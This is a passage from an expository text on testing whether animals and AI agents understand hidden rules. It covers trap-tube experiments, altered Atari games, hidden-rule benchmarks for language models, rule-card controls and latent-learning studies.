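The off-centre trap is strong evidence that Rb didn't understand the trap, because knowing about the trap and following the distance rule called for different actions, and the wrong action lost the reward. The inverted tube is much weaker evidence. Pushing from either end gets the food, so even an animal that knows the trap is harmless has no reason to change its habit.

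Adult humans do the same thing. Psychologists gave similar tubes to ten undergraduates and asked them to push out a sweet. The students avoided every working trap. When the traps were harmless and the sweet lay nearer to one end, they still put the stick into the far end on 36 of 40 trials. When it lay exactly in the middle, they chose each end equally often. They evidently chose the far end to push the sweet a shorter distance, not because of the trap. Another 19 students looked at diagrams of two rakes, one on the same side as a hole that could not catch the reward. Most chose the other rake, and explained that this made losing the reward less likely. If we applied the same standard to these students as to Rb, we would conclude that they didn't understand holes.

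Seed and colleagues add that random choices between the ends of the inverted tube wouldn't prove much either. The animal may have realised that the trap is harmless, or it may have learned to avoid one exact shape, which it no longer recognises upside down. Animals with and without understanding could plausibly produce either result, so each has a likelihood ratio not far from 1.

Tests that ruled out one simple rule often left another as a possible explanation. Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found two chimpanzees that solved the trap-tube task, and a second experiment ruled out the distance rule. But *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020) points out that they could still have been following the rule "push the food away from the trap", which chimpanzees tend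 to do even when the trap is upside down.

### A tube with two traps

*Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks, Corvus frugilegus* (Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton, 2006) describes a test in which a rook always loses the food if it chooses wrongly, and no single visual cue always indicates the right choice. The rook has to pull food along a tube towards one of two traps. Some traps have a black disc at the bottom, so food falls in and stays there. Others have the disc at the top, so food slides across it. If a trap has no disc, food falls out through it.

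| Design | The two traps | Change to the tube | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disc at bottom; disc at top | None | Pull away from the disc at the bottom |
| B | Disc at bottom; no disc | None | Pull away from the disc at the bottom |
| C | Disc at top; no disc | Plugs block both ends | Pull away from the disc at the top |
| D | Disc at top; no disc | Tube rests on the shelf | Pull towards the disc at the top |

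Seven of eight rooks learned the first design they met, A or B, within 30 to 140 trials, and all seven immediately solved the other one. They could still have done this by habitually avoiding a disc at the bottom. Designs C and D both use the same two traps, neither of which had caught the food before, but they require opposite actions. The food can only leave by falling through when the ends are plugged, and only by the end when the tube is on the shelf. A bird that always avoided or always approached the disc at the top would fail one of these two designs.

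Each rook had 20 trials on each design. Six performed at chance on both, and one female passed both. Tebbich and colleagues suggest that she may have abstracted a rule without understanding any unobservable forces.

Similar results from chimpanzees suggest that the six that failed had learned more than just to avoid the bottom disc. Seed and colleagues describe chimpanzees that learned a box version of the task, moving the food with their fingers. Only one of them passed the equivalents of both C and D. The experimenters later gave the experienced chimpanzees a new apparatus that differed in size, shape, colour and material. These chimpanzees solved it quickly, while only one of a group of inexperienced chimpanzees solved it within 150 trials. So chimpanzees that had failed one transfer test had still learned something they could use in another.

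Small details of a task can also hide what an animal knows. When twenty chimpanzees had to choose between two rakes already in position, one of which would drag the food into a trap, they performed at chance for the first ten trials. With a single rake they could place themselves, 80% pulled from the correct side on the first trial. Seed and colleagues list clumsiness, low motivation, distraction and trouble seeing the relevant feature as further reasons an animal might fail. A failed transfer test shows that the agent's way of succeeding did not carry over to that version of the task, but finding out why takes further tests.

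One way to learn more is to hide the mechanism but keep the cue. Seed and Call gave young children a transparent box with traps. Four of eight children aged two and a half solved it, as did all eight aged three and a half. For other children, a cover hid the traps and barriers, and stickers marked their positions. No child of either age solved this version in 40 trials. If the first group had only learned that one visible feature meant losing the reward, the stickers should have worked about as well. Apes showed a similar difference with strings. Eight of twelve chimpanzees and bonobos learned to pull an unbroken string with food attached, but none learned to choose correctly when a cover hid the strings and other strings stuck to the cover showed which hidden one was broken.

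Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue that passing a transfer test doesn't prove that an animal reasoned. Researchers assume that the new task is similar enough to old ones for the animal to make sense of it, but different enough that only higher-order reasoning could solve it. Povinelli and Henley argue that there is no principled way to strike this balance. Their objection matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether rooks have a concept of gravity, but less to an evaluator who wants to know where an agent will keep succeeding. The rook that passed C and D was using some method, whatever it was, that worked in more situations than avoiding the bottom disc.

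### Simpler Atari games

Experimenters can test a trained network in a changed environment thousands of times without tiring it or teaching it anything. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) does this with games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console that reinforcement learning researchers have long used as a standard test. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory as a game runs.

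Pong, a simple form of table tennis, provides the clearest example. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height, and networks trained on Pong learn to use it. *Importance maps*, pictures of which parts of the screen affect a network's choices, don't reveal this because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as you would expect if the agent were watching the ball.

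In the variant called Lazy Enemy, the opponent stands still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits it back. The ball is as visible as before and obeys the same physics, so an agent that follows the ball can play as well as before, but one that follows the opponent's paddle no longer has a cue for where to move.

Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested at least three people on each game. Some of the average scores are below.

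| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | PPO trained on changed game | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: another maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing: only one arm works | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
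| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

Agents trained on Lazy Enemy scored 18.1, so the variant isn't too hard for PPO. The original agents lost nearly 29 points on it because of what they had learned. They still played it about as well as the people, who were bad at both versions. An evaluator who compared only the scores on the changed game would see no difference between the original agents and the people.

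The zeros in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong need a different explanation. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to reach her joey and earns points for punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safe, but this makes the game easier only for a player who already knows where to go. People's scores rose fivefold, while agents that trained on the safe version also scored zero. Delfosse and colleagues say that the original agents had never seen a reward for reaching the end of the level. These agents knew part of the goal rule, that punching monkeys earns points, but the change removed the monkeys. Their failure shows a gap in their knowledge, but it doesn't show that they relied on a shortcut.

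Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They concentrated on simplifications because earlier studies had shown agents failing on more complicated versions of their games, which people struggle with too. If people do as well or better on the changed game, greater difficulty can't explain why the agents do worse.

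HackAtari had by then grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The researchers tested agents trained by six algorithms, among them DQN, PPO and IMPALA, on 17 games and about 30 variations. In Frostbite, for instance, the ice blocks stop drifting. In Space Invaders, the player's shields shift sideways by one or three pixels, a change people often don't notice. Every type of agent did significantly worse on the changed games overall.

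As a human control, 128 people (the paper also gives 134) each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. Scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist, and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man. The Bank Heist variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player but gives a larger reward for each robbery. The Ms. Pac-Man variation has a new maze, and scores perhaps fell because players were tired or had memorised a safe route. On the same 15 variations, IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 games, and the other deep-learning agents generally did worse.

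Two details make the contrast less stark. The researchers picked these 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and people seemed likely to do well, so the results don't show how often a random simplification would break an agent. IMPALA's average score across the wider set of changed games also remained above that of expert human players, although it had dropped a long way from a very high score. The drop is good evidence that some of IMPALA's skill depended on details of the original games, but it doesn't show that the agent had learned nothing general.

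Agents that receive a list of objects instead of raw pixels lost less of their scores. Among these, SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees based on the objects' properties, had the smallest overall drop of any agent, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected the agents given object lists, partly because their designers gave them a system that already separates an object, such as a car, from its colour. When Blüml and colleagues changed how the games worked, even these agents usually lost a large part of their scores.

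### Is the comparison with people fair?

The people had 15 minutes to get used to the changed game, but the networks could not learn from one attempt to the next because their connections were fixed during the test. People also played the changed game last, after about half an hour on the original, so practice alone might have raised their scores. A second group that kept playing the original game would have shown by how much.

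Each network had trained on 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. The people had far less practice, but they already knew about balls, cars and mazes before they started.

How fair it is to compare a person with a fixed network depends on whether the change requires learning. When the opponent in Pong stops moving, an agent that follows the ball has nothing to learn, so it doesn't matter that the network can't learn. In one-armed Boxing, a player has to discover that one of its punches no longer works. A person may adapt after a few punches, but the experimenters switched off learning in the network, so it can't adapt unless its training prepared it to. Its drop in score from 90.9 to 1.9 is therefore weak evidence that it misunderstood the original game.

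There are two ways to make the comparison fairer. One is to count only a person's first attempt at the changed game. The other is to let the network keep learning and measure how much new experience it needs compared with an untrained network. If the trained network learned something that applies to the new version, it should need less.

### Learning one hidden rule after another

*AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests both fixed networks and networks that keep learning. The game has a board of 36 squares with a bucket at each corner. Nine objects of various shapes and colours appear at random, and the agent clears the board by putting them into buckets. A hidden rule determines which moves the game accepts. It might assign each colour to a bucket or require the buckets to be used in clockwise order. The agent loses a point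 for each rejected move.

Two kinds of reinforcement learning agent were trained. The *feature-centric* agent receives a separate map of the board for each colour and shape, marking the squares where that feature appears. The *object-centric* agent receives a list of objects, each with its colour, shape and position.

The researchers trained the feature-centric agent with objects only on the white squares of a checkerboard pattern, then tested it with objects anywhere. Its error rate rose from about 25–35% to 55–75% for most rules. Under a rule that gives each colour one bucket, random guessing is wrong 75% of the time, so the worst of these results are no better than chance.

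The agent's design accounts for much of this. It chooses one of 36 squares and one of 4 buckets, which gives 144 actions. Half of the squares were always empty during training, and the software blocks actions on empty squares, so the agent never tried 72 of its 144 actions. It had not learned anything about what to do on those squares, right or wrong, because nothing in its design treated a red square in one place as the same kind of thing as a red square in another.

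The object-centric agent was trained with 9 objects and tested with 16. Its errors rose only modestly when the rule depended on colour or shape alone, but often much more when the rule depended on the order of moves. Since the two agents faced different changes, these results don't show which one generalises better.

The second set of experiments lets the agents keep training. An agent first learns one rule and then a second, and Mathew and colleagues compare the training it needs for the second rule with the training a new agent needs:

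T = training needed after the first rule / training needed from scratch

A value below 1 means that the first rule helped, and a value above 1 means that it interfered. The object-centric agent's results make sense. Rules about bucket order helped with other rules about bucket order, colour and shape rules helped with one another, and rules of different kinds often interfered. The feature-centric agent's results were erratic. In several cases, agents that had already learned the clockwise rule took longer than new agents to learn the same rule.

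Earlier learning reduced training the most when the new rule combined two simpler ones. One such rule combined clearing the board in reading order with a rule about the nearest bucket. After learning the two parts separately, the object-centric agent needed about a fifth of the usual training, while the feature-centric agent needed only slightly less than usual. Another rule combined a colour rule with the clockwise rule. Learning both parts first halved the object-centric agent's training, but learning unrelated rules first could more than triple it. Unrelated rules mostly multiplied the feature-centric agent's training by 1.2 to 1.8.

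Mathew and colleagues see the object-centric agent's larger gains and larger losses as a sign that it had learned something closer to a concept. This fits the rewired door, where an agent that knows the old rule well should do worse at first than one that guesses. But a rigid habit would also interfere with new learning, so the losses alone can't show whether the agent learned a concept or a habit. The gains are better evidence, but they don't all favour the object-centric agent. The biggest saving reported for the colour and clockwise combination, with T of about 0.13, came from a feature-centric agent that had first learned only the colour rule.

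### Language models that learn between attempts

A language model can learn during a test without any change to its network, by using a record of what happened earlier. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of learning with 20 text games that have invented rules, some of which deliberately contradict common sense. In an office game called SynergyCorp, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player win promotion and working hard doesn't. A model can't get this from its training, so it has to find it out by playing.

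An agent plays the five hardest games ten times each and the others five times each. Ten of the games are the same on every attempt, so an agent can improve by remembering a map or a recipe. In the other ten, the characters, menus or layouts change between attempts, but the rules stay the same.

The benchmark expresses scores as percentages of a reference score for each game, usually the best possible, and measures improvement in two ways. *Learning gain* is the average of the last few scores minus the average of the first few, using two scores at each end for a five-attempt game and three for a ten-attempt game. *Learning slope* is the slope of the best-fit straight line through all the scores. An agent that scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 60 has a learning gain of 60 − 25 = 35 points and a learning slope of 11 points per attempt.

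Both measures penalise an agent that works out the rules during its first attempt, because it has little room left to improve. They need to be read alongside the scores themselves:

| Player | Best score | Mean score | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best student on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
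| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

All the models in the table used the same harness, an open-source coding agent called OpenCode. As with ARC-AGI-3, the harness made a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a best score of 57.0 with OpenCode and 74.3 with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

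Li and colleagues emphasise that the top human players beat every agent, but they compare the highest scorer among 21 to 30 students on each game, chosen afterwards, with each model's average over three trials. Of the eleven models run with OpenCode, only GPT-5 Mini did worse than the average student. The agents could also write code, which the students weren't allowed to do, and in one game the successful agents used programs to work out the hidden rules.

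A control in which the agent forgets everything between attempts shows how much of its score comes from learning. Without memory, Opus 5 had a learning gain of −5.1, but its best score was still 53.4, higher than the average student's. An agent can therefore score well on an unfamiliar game through sensible play within a single attempt.

To find out what agents carry forward, Li and colleagues took the ten changing games and made a control version of each that stays the same throughout. Agents played both versions ten times, with these learning slopes:

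| Agent | Changing | Same every time | Lost when details change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.57 | 3.16 | −0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.51 | 4.10 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.31 | 4.19 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.76 | 4.50 | 1.73 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.34 | 4.49 | 2.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.23 | 4.90 | 2.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.78 | 3.72 | 1.94 |

In a game that stays the same, an agent can improve by learning the rules or by remembering which choices worked. When the details change, remembered choices become much less useful. Sonnet 5 improved the fastest of the seven agents when nothing changed but came sixth in the changing games, so an evaluator who saw only the first result would have called it the best learner. Qwen's advantage in changing games is small and may well be noise, since its figures cover only nine games with three trials each.

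The logs show both kinds of learning. In a game called Poisoner, the player chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes. Opus 5 compared the dishes he had accepted with those he had refused, worked out a condition involving five features, and repeatedly scored 100 by applying it to new menus. GPT-5 Mini relied on a shortcut instead, writing itself a note to keep serving the dish at the same position on the menu. In three of its five attempts it did this at all three banquets, although the king had accepted some dishes from that position and refused others.

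Changing the details won't expose every false rule. In GemForge, a game of combining gems that stays the same on every attempt, Opus 5 saw one combination fail and concluded that it should never combine gems of that level. It then treated its list of recipes as complete and repeated a plan that scored 426 points, when the best possible score was 791. Because it followed its false rule, it never tried the combinations that could have proved the rule wrong. An evaluator could catch this by offering a version of the game that the agent can win only with a combination it has ruled out.

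Agents can also fail in a new situation even when they know the rules. In Haunted Inn, the player assigns guests to rooms subject to hidden taboos, and the guests change with each attempt. Opus 5 wrote down the relevant taboos correctly, but gave each guest the first room that looked safe and had none left for the last guest. On its next attempt, it kept rooms free for the guests with the fewest options. Opus 5 would have scored just as poorly on the failed attempt if it had never discovered the taboos.

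## Giving the agent the rules to see what it was missing

Failures like the one in Haunted Inn can lead an evaluator to make the opposite mistake and conclude that an agent doesn't know the rules when it does. In the key-and-door game, an agent that knows it needs the matching key can still misread the frame's colour, plan a route that takes too many steps, or drop the key on the way. It would then score about the same as an agent that doesn't know what the keys are for.

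The simplest check is to tell the agent the rules. If it then plays almost perfectly, the rules were what it lacked. If it still fails, something else is wrong too.

### Separating the causes

Since an agent may misread the state as well as lack the rules, a full control varies both. The evaluator runs the same agent with and without the true rules, and with and without a clean description of the state, such as a list of objects and positions in place of raw pixels. This table shows what the agent still has to do for itself in each condition:

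| | Rules hidden | Rules stated |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw state** | Read the state, find the rules, plan, act | Read the state, plan, act |
| **Clean state** | Find the rules, plan, act | Plan, act |

Suppose an agent wins 10% of levels when it sees the raw state and isn't told the rules. If telling it the rules raises this to 90%, it lacked the rules. If a clean state alone raises it to 90%, the agent could find the rules once it could see what was happening. If neither helps alone but the two together raise it to 90%, the agent lacked both, and an evaluator who had tried only one would have wrongly blamed its planning. If it stays at 10% even with both, the problem is probably in planning or acting.

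This works only if each addition supplies one kind of information. A statement of the rules should cover what actions do and what counts as winning, but not strategy. A description of the state shouldn't use the word "key" for an object if the player is supposed to discover that it opens doors.

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of LS20, the key-turning game from ARC-AGI-3. When the model received the screen as 4,096 numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With a picture of the same screen, it needed only 12 to 24. On a harder level the picture wasn't enough, but a briefing on the objects and mechanics let the model finish in 6 actions. Banwait concludes that the model could plan and had failed because it misperceived the screen. But the briefing also contained rules, so the model may instead have seen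 the screen correctly and not known what the objects did. Each condition was run only once.

A stronger model can also supply a clean state by describing it. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) reports that on static picture puzzles, a weak model working from a strong model's descriptions did nearly as well as the strong model did alone.

### Games in a line of text

The 70 games in *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) have little visual difficulty. Each shows the player a short string of characters, usually on one line, and hides both the rules and the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the games. It won 69 when given a short statement of each game's mechanics and winning condition, but no strategy. In the one game it still didn't win, it cleared seven of eight levels, up from two.

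The rules were nearly all that Gemini was missing in these games. Many of the games have a sandbox where players can experiment without using up their steps, and Gemini almost stopped using it once it had the rules. Battleday and colleagues didn't test whether extra text of any kind would have helped, but that seems unlikely to explain 51 more wins.

They also rewrote five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings. Gemini cleared every level of all five without being told the rules, in about as many steps as people took. This suggests that much of the originals' difficulty was visual, although the rewritten versions could only approximate the games' spatial logic.

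### Path puzzles with hidden rules

In *WITNESS*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran controls on both the rules and the state. In their puzzles, inspired by the video game *The Witness*, the player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal. Hidden rules determine which paths are valid. A model sees the board as a text map with a legend. When it submits an invalid path, the game highlights the cells that broke a rule.

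An automated pipeline generates the rules and levels and then filters them. Two independently written versions of each rule have to agree on which paths are valid. A level survives only if:

- removing the rule would make more paths valid, so the rule matters there;
- the shortest solution takes at least five actions;
- none of a set of simple heuristics solves it;
- random play wins with a probability of at most 0.004, or 1 in 250.

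The filters rejected 97% of candidate levels and left 760. The pipeline also lists plausible wrong rules for each game and, for each wrong rule, includes a level whose stored solution contradicts it. This makes it harder for an agent to get through a game with a false theory, as Opus 4.7 got through the first level of KA59, but it covers only the wrong rules on the list.

Twenty-two games are for training, eight are for validation, and 17, with 20 levels each, are private. Four of the validation games combine training rules in new ways, and the other four use basic rules, or *primitives*, that never appear in training. "Held out" here means only that Ning and colleagues did not train on a game. Commercial models may have been trained on text about the original game's rules.

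Ning and colleagues tested 18 models on the private games, five times each, so each model had 1,700 chances to solve a level. The best, Claude Fable 5, solved 414 of them, or 24%. A run ends at the first unsolved level, so Fable never reached most of the levels it didn't solve. It completed 2 of its 85 runs, which means it met at most 83 levels it couldn't solve, and it solved at least 83% of the levels it reached.

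### What the rule cards changed

For the eight validation games, Ning and colleagues wrote *rule cards* that state the mechanics and winning condition. As a control, they wrote general advice of the same length about observing carefully and testing ideas, without revealing any hidden rules. Both texts said which action moved in which direction. The scores below use the ARC-AGI-3 formula on the first five levels, and the numbers in brackets show how many of 40 runs cleared all five.

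| Model | No extra text | General advice | Rule card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 (25) | 68.8 (30) | 98.6 (40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 (30) | 63.6 (34) | 97.8 (40) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 (5) | 9.1 (6) | 10.1 (6) |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 15.9 (7) | 20.2 (8) | 47.7 (31) |

With the rules, Opus 5 solved everything, so it could already read the board, plan and act well enough. But it had cleared all five levels in 30 of 40 runs without them, so it could usually find rules good enough to win. Much of its 38-point gain must therefore have come from skipping experiments, which took many actions. The human reference makes this effect larger because it comes from people who had to work the rules out.

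Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, gained 2.1 points from the card. It gained about half as much from general advice, and the remaining point is well within the variation between runs. An agent that already knew the rules would also gain little from the card, but it would have scored well without it. Qwen scored badly even with the card, so it was missing something other than the rules.

To control for how the state was presented, Ning and colleagues replaced the text board with the raw 64 by 64 grid on the private games. Opus 5's score hardly changed, going from 30.6 to 30.3, while Opus 4.8 fell from 22.8 to 11.0, Kimi K3 from 24.6 to 8.7, and Qwen from 6.4 to 1.0. So Qwen has trouble reading raw screens. But it also failed the rule-card test, where it had the clean text board, which suggests that it has trouble planning or applying a written rule to a board.

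The two controls used different games and settings, and nobody ran the rule cards with raw grids. The top right cell of the two-by-two table is therefore empty for every model, and the gains from rules and from a clean state can't be compared directly.

Tools for writing code can supply some of the missing planning. Opus 5's score on the private games rose from 30.6 to 68.1 with a harness that let it write code, even though it had to work from the raw grid. Some of the programs submitted path after path until the game accepted one. The score was 55.3 when Ning and colleagues gave no credit for the first level won by such brute force or without the model's involvement, or for any level after it.

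### What training transferred

Ning and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B on the 22 training games with reinforcement learning. It received a reward for each level it solved, a bonus for finishing a game, and a small penalty for each call to the model, but no reward for stating a correct rule.

The trained model improved on the validation games with new combinations of rules and on those with new primitives. On the private games, its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it solved 122 levels, up from 67. These scores are lower than the 6.4 above because the model ran without its extended reasoning. It also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside tests of rule-finding, most clearly on decoding invented ciphers. A smaller model with 9 billion parameters learned nothing from the same training.

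Before training, a rule card helped Qwen by 1 point more than general advice did. After ten rounds of training, it helped by 27.5 points more. This suggests that training made Qwen much better at using rules it was given, but only somewhat better at finding them. An evaluator who tested only the original model would have concluded that not knowing the rules wasn't its problem, which was true only until training reduced its other problems.

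Even 47.7 may be too low, because the trained model often reasoned about the rules until it ran out of space when it had a card in the prompt. In that setting, 57% of its replies contained no plan, and the harness played a random move when that happened.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured an agent's knowledge of the rules and its success at the task in the same sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol played six puzzle games by mouse and keyboard, with or without a card stating the rules, while the researchers periodically asked it what the rules were. The card raised the share of rules it stated correctly from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. In 7 of the 16 sessions where its final answers stated every rule correctly, it still left levels unsolved. The researchers also tested the agent with and without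 a program that handled the menus, which didn't reliably help.

Bolt Unscrew, one of the games, shows the limits of the agents' knowledge. The player frees boards by moving their screws into a few empty holes. Moving a screw without freeing a board uses up a hole, and a player with no holes left is stuck. When one hole remained, three quarters of the agents' moves filled it and ended the level. In 28 of 55 such moves, the agent had predicted that the move would free a board.

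Sol also had trouble recognizing that it was stuck. Zhang and colleagues restored 24 lost positions and let it continue. It recovered in 8, and usually attributed rejected moves to its clicks. When they told it that the position required recovery, it recovered in 23. But most of the runs that recovered after a hint later created another dead end.

An agent that can state the rule that a screw needs an empty hole, but can't tell whether its next move will free a board, has only part of the understanding it needs to predict and plan, so its problem seems to be more than poor planning.

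*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether agents understood a rule and whether they could act on it. Its 160 tasks have invented rules, such as the order in which to load coloured blocks into a box. Each task has three alternative rules, so an agent that always does the same thing can satisfy at most one. Before an agent acted, the researchers asked a separate copy of it a multiple-choice question about the rule. When given the rule, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of these questions correctly for computer tasks but succeeded on only 57.7% of the matching runs. The gap was wider for tasks with a simulated robot, where it answered 98.0% correctly and succeeded on 19.6% of runs. Without the rule, none of the three models tested succeeded on more than 8.1% of computer tasks or on any robot task.

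Picking a rule from a list is easier than following it through a long job, so some of the failures on computer tasks may be lapses in applying the rule. In the robot tasks, the problem seems to be mostly physical. In one run, Astra chose the right block first, failed to settle it into its cell, tried repeatedly to grip it again, and gave up. It gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs, which suggests it had usually detected that it hadn't done what the rule required. *RoboARC* (2026), which sorts failures on robot puzzles by cause, attributes 38% of failed attempts to execution, 25% to planning and 5% to perception in its standard setting. Beger and colleagues found a similar gap without any physical task, in models that stated the right rule for a static puzzle but gave the wrong answer.

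### When an agent beats its own rule card

An agent's score when given the rules does not seem to be a ceiling on what it could achieve by discovering them. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025), an agent built on a small language model started Minesweeper knowing only the available actions. It had to clear a 5 by 5 grid with three hidden mines. Its success rate peaked at 54%, while the same model, untrained but given the true rules, won 26% of games.

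The agent that found its own rules had two other advantages. Every five games it updated a strategy playbook as well as a rulebook, and reinforcement learning adjusted its network according to whether it won. Under the rules of Minesweeper, a number shows how many mines are in the neighbouring cells. The playbook also included the inference that if a number equals the count of unopened neighbours, all of them are mines. This follows from the rules, but a weak model may not work it out during a game.

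The agent's lead probably didn't come from better rules. Its rulebook described the numbers correctly but gave two conditions for winning, one of which can't be met because it requires opening every cell, including the mines.

A further experiment shows how much general skill contributed. Wang and colleagues took a model trained only on Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, and froze its network. It then played Minesweeper, updating only its written rules and playbook, and reached 46.9%. This was 21 points above the baseline, compared with 28 points for the agent trained on Minesweeper.

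The written rules mattered. When the researchers removed the rulebook, the agent barely improved with training, and when it wrote its rules once and never revised them, it improved briefly and then got worse. But the researchers compared the agent's own rules only with no rules or outdated ones. To find out whether discovering the rules is better than being told them, they would have to train a second agent the same way, let it keep a playbook, and give it the true rules from the start.

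## Asking questions about the environment after free exploration

Most of the agents described so far learned their games while trying to win them. That complicates any test of what they know, because an agent rewarded for winning may learn only what winning requires. In the key-and-door game, an agent that has won with the red key has no reason to try the blue key on a red frame, since that would use up its only try at the door. If an evaluator later asks what the blue key does, the agent may not know, even if it was capable of finding out.

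In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that trained networks are prone to this problem. Networks often fail at *latent learning*, learning information that is irrelevant to the current task but might be useful in a later one. When the researchers gave a system an idealised memory that always retrieved the relevant past experiences, it generalised better on many of the same problems. So the experiences had contained useful information, but training hadn't stored it in a form the network could use for a new purpose.

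An evaluator can avoid the problem by removing the reward. The agent first explores the environment without a score. The evaluator then asks questions that the agent couldn't have practised.

### Rats that learned without food

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik tried this on rats. They ran hungry rats through a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions and counted how often the rats entered blind alleys. One group found food at the end on every run, another never did, and a third found food only from day 11 onwards.

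Each rat ran once a day, so the third group had eaten in the maze only once before its run on day 12. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on that run it did as well as the group that had found food every day. If rats learned only from food, the third group should have done about as well as the other group did on its second day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had already learned the layout but had no reason to use it until there was food to reach.

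Spence and Lippitt, at the University of Iowa, designed a test that was harder to prepare for. Their Y-shaped maze had water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. For a week, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty visited both ends equally often. The experimenters then made half the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the first run, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the opposite. The training had favoured neither arm, so a habit of turning one way can't explain the result.

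Tolman thought that rats build a *cognitive map*, a representation of the maze that they can use to reach different goals. Many textbooks say that his experiments refuted the behaviourists, who explained learning by the effects of reward. Jensen (2006) disputes this in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory textbooks. He argues that the experiments don't show unequivocally that learning can occur without reinforcement, and that behavioural theories can explain the results without a cognitive map.

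The rats did get some reward. After each run, Spence and Lippitt put them in a cage with other rats, and the rats may also have liked getting out of the maze. In *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, Philip Jensen reported three studies, one of which was hard to explain by reinforcement and another by a cognitive map. He preferred a theory in which rats' avoidance of blind alleys plays a large role.

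Another of Tolman's arguments for maps has also weakened. He and his colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, blocked it, and found that many chose a new path pointing towards the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis of such experiments, found that the result replicates poorly and found little evidence of shortcutting. In the original experiment, the only light in the room was a lamp behind the food, so the rats might simply have headed towards it.

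Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, describe a program that shows latent learning without storing the transition rule itself. As it explores, the program learns a quantity M(s, a, s′), the number of times it expects to visit state s′ after taking action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. When a reward R appears somewhere, the program can work out the value of each action straight away:

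value of a in s = Σ M(s, a, s′) × R(s′), summed over all states s′

M depends on the program's habits as well as the environment's rules, because it counts the visits that followed from how the program behaved. This could explain an old finding that exploration helped rats more when each run ended where food would later appear than when the experimenters removed them from anywhere in the maze. The program showed the same pattern in simulated mazes.

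If a passage closed, however, M would be out of date, and the program would need new experience to correct it. So an agent that succeeds after a reward appears or moves has learned something useful without being rewarded for it, but it may not know the transition rule. To test whether it does, an evaluator also needs to ask other kinds of question.

### Turning a question into a new environment

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, propose a general procedure for this, called WorldTest. They describe an environment without rewards as

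M = ⟨S, A, O, T, Ω⟩

M is the whole environment. S is its set of states, A the actions, O the observations an agent can receive, T the transition rule, and Ω the rule that determines what the agent observes. M has no goal rule yet.

An *environment-level query* is a computable function q that takes an environment and returns an answer:

q: 𝔐 → Y

where 𝔐 is the set of possible environments and Y is the set of possible answers. In words, it is a question whose answer depends on how the environment works as a whole, and not just on what happened in one run.

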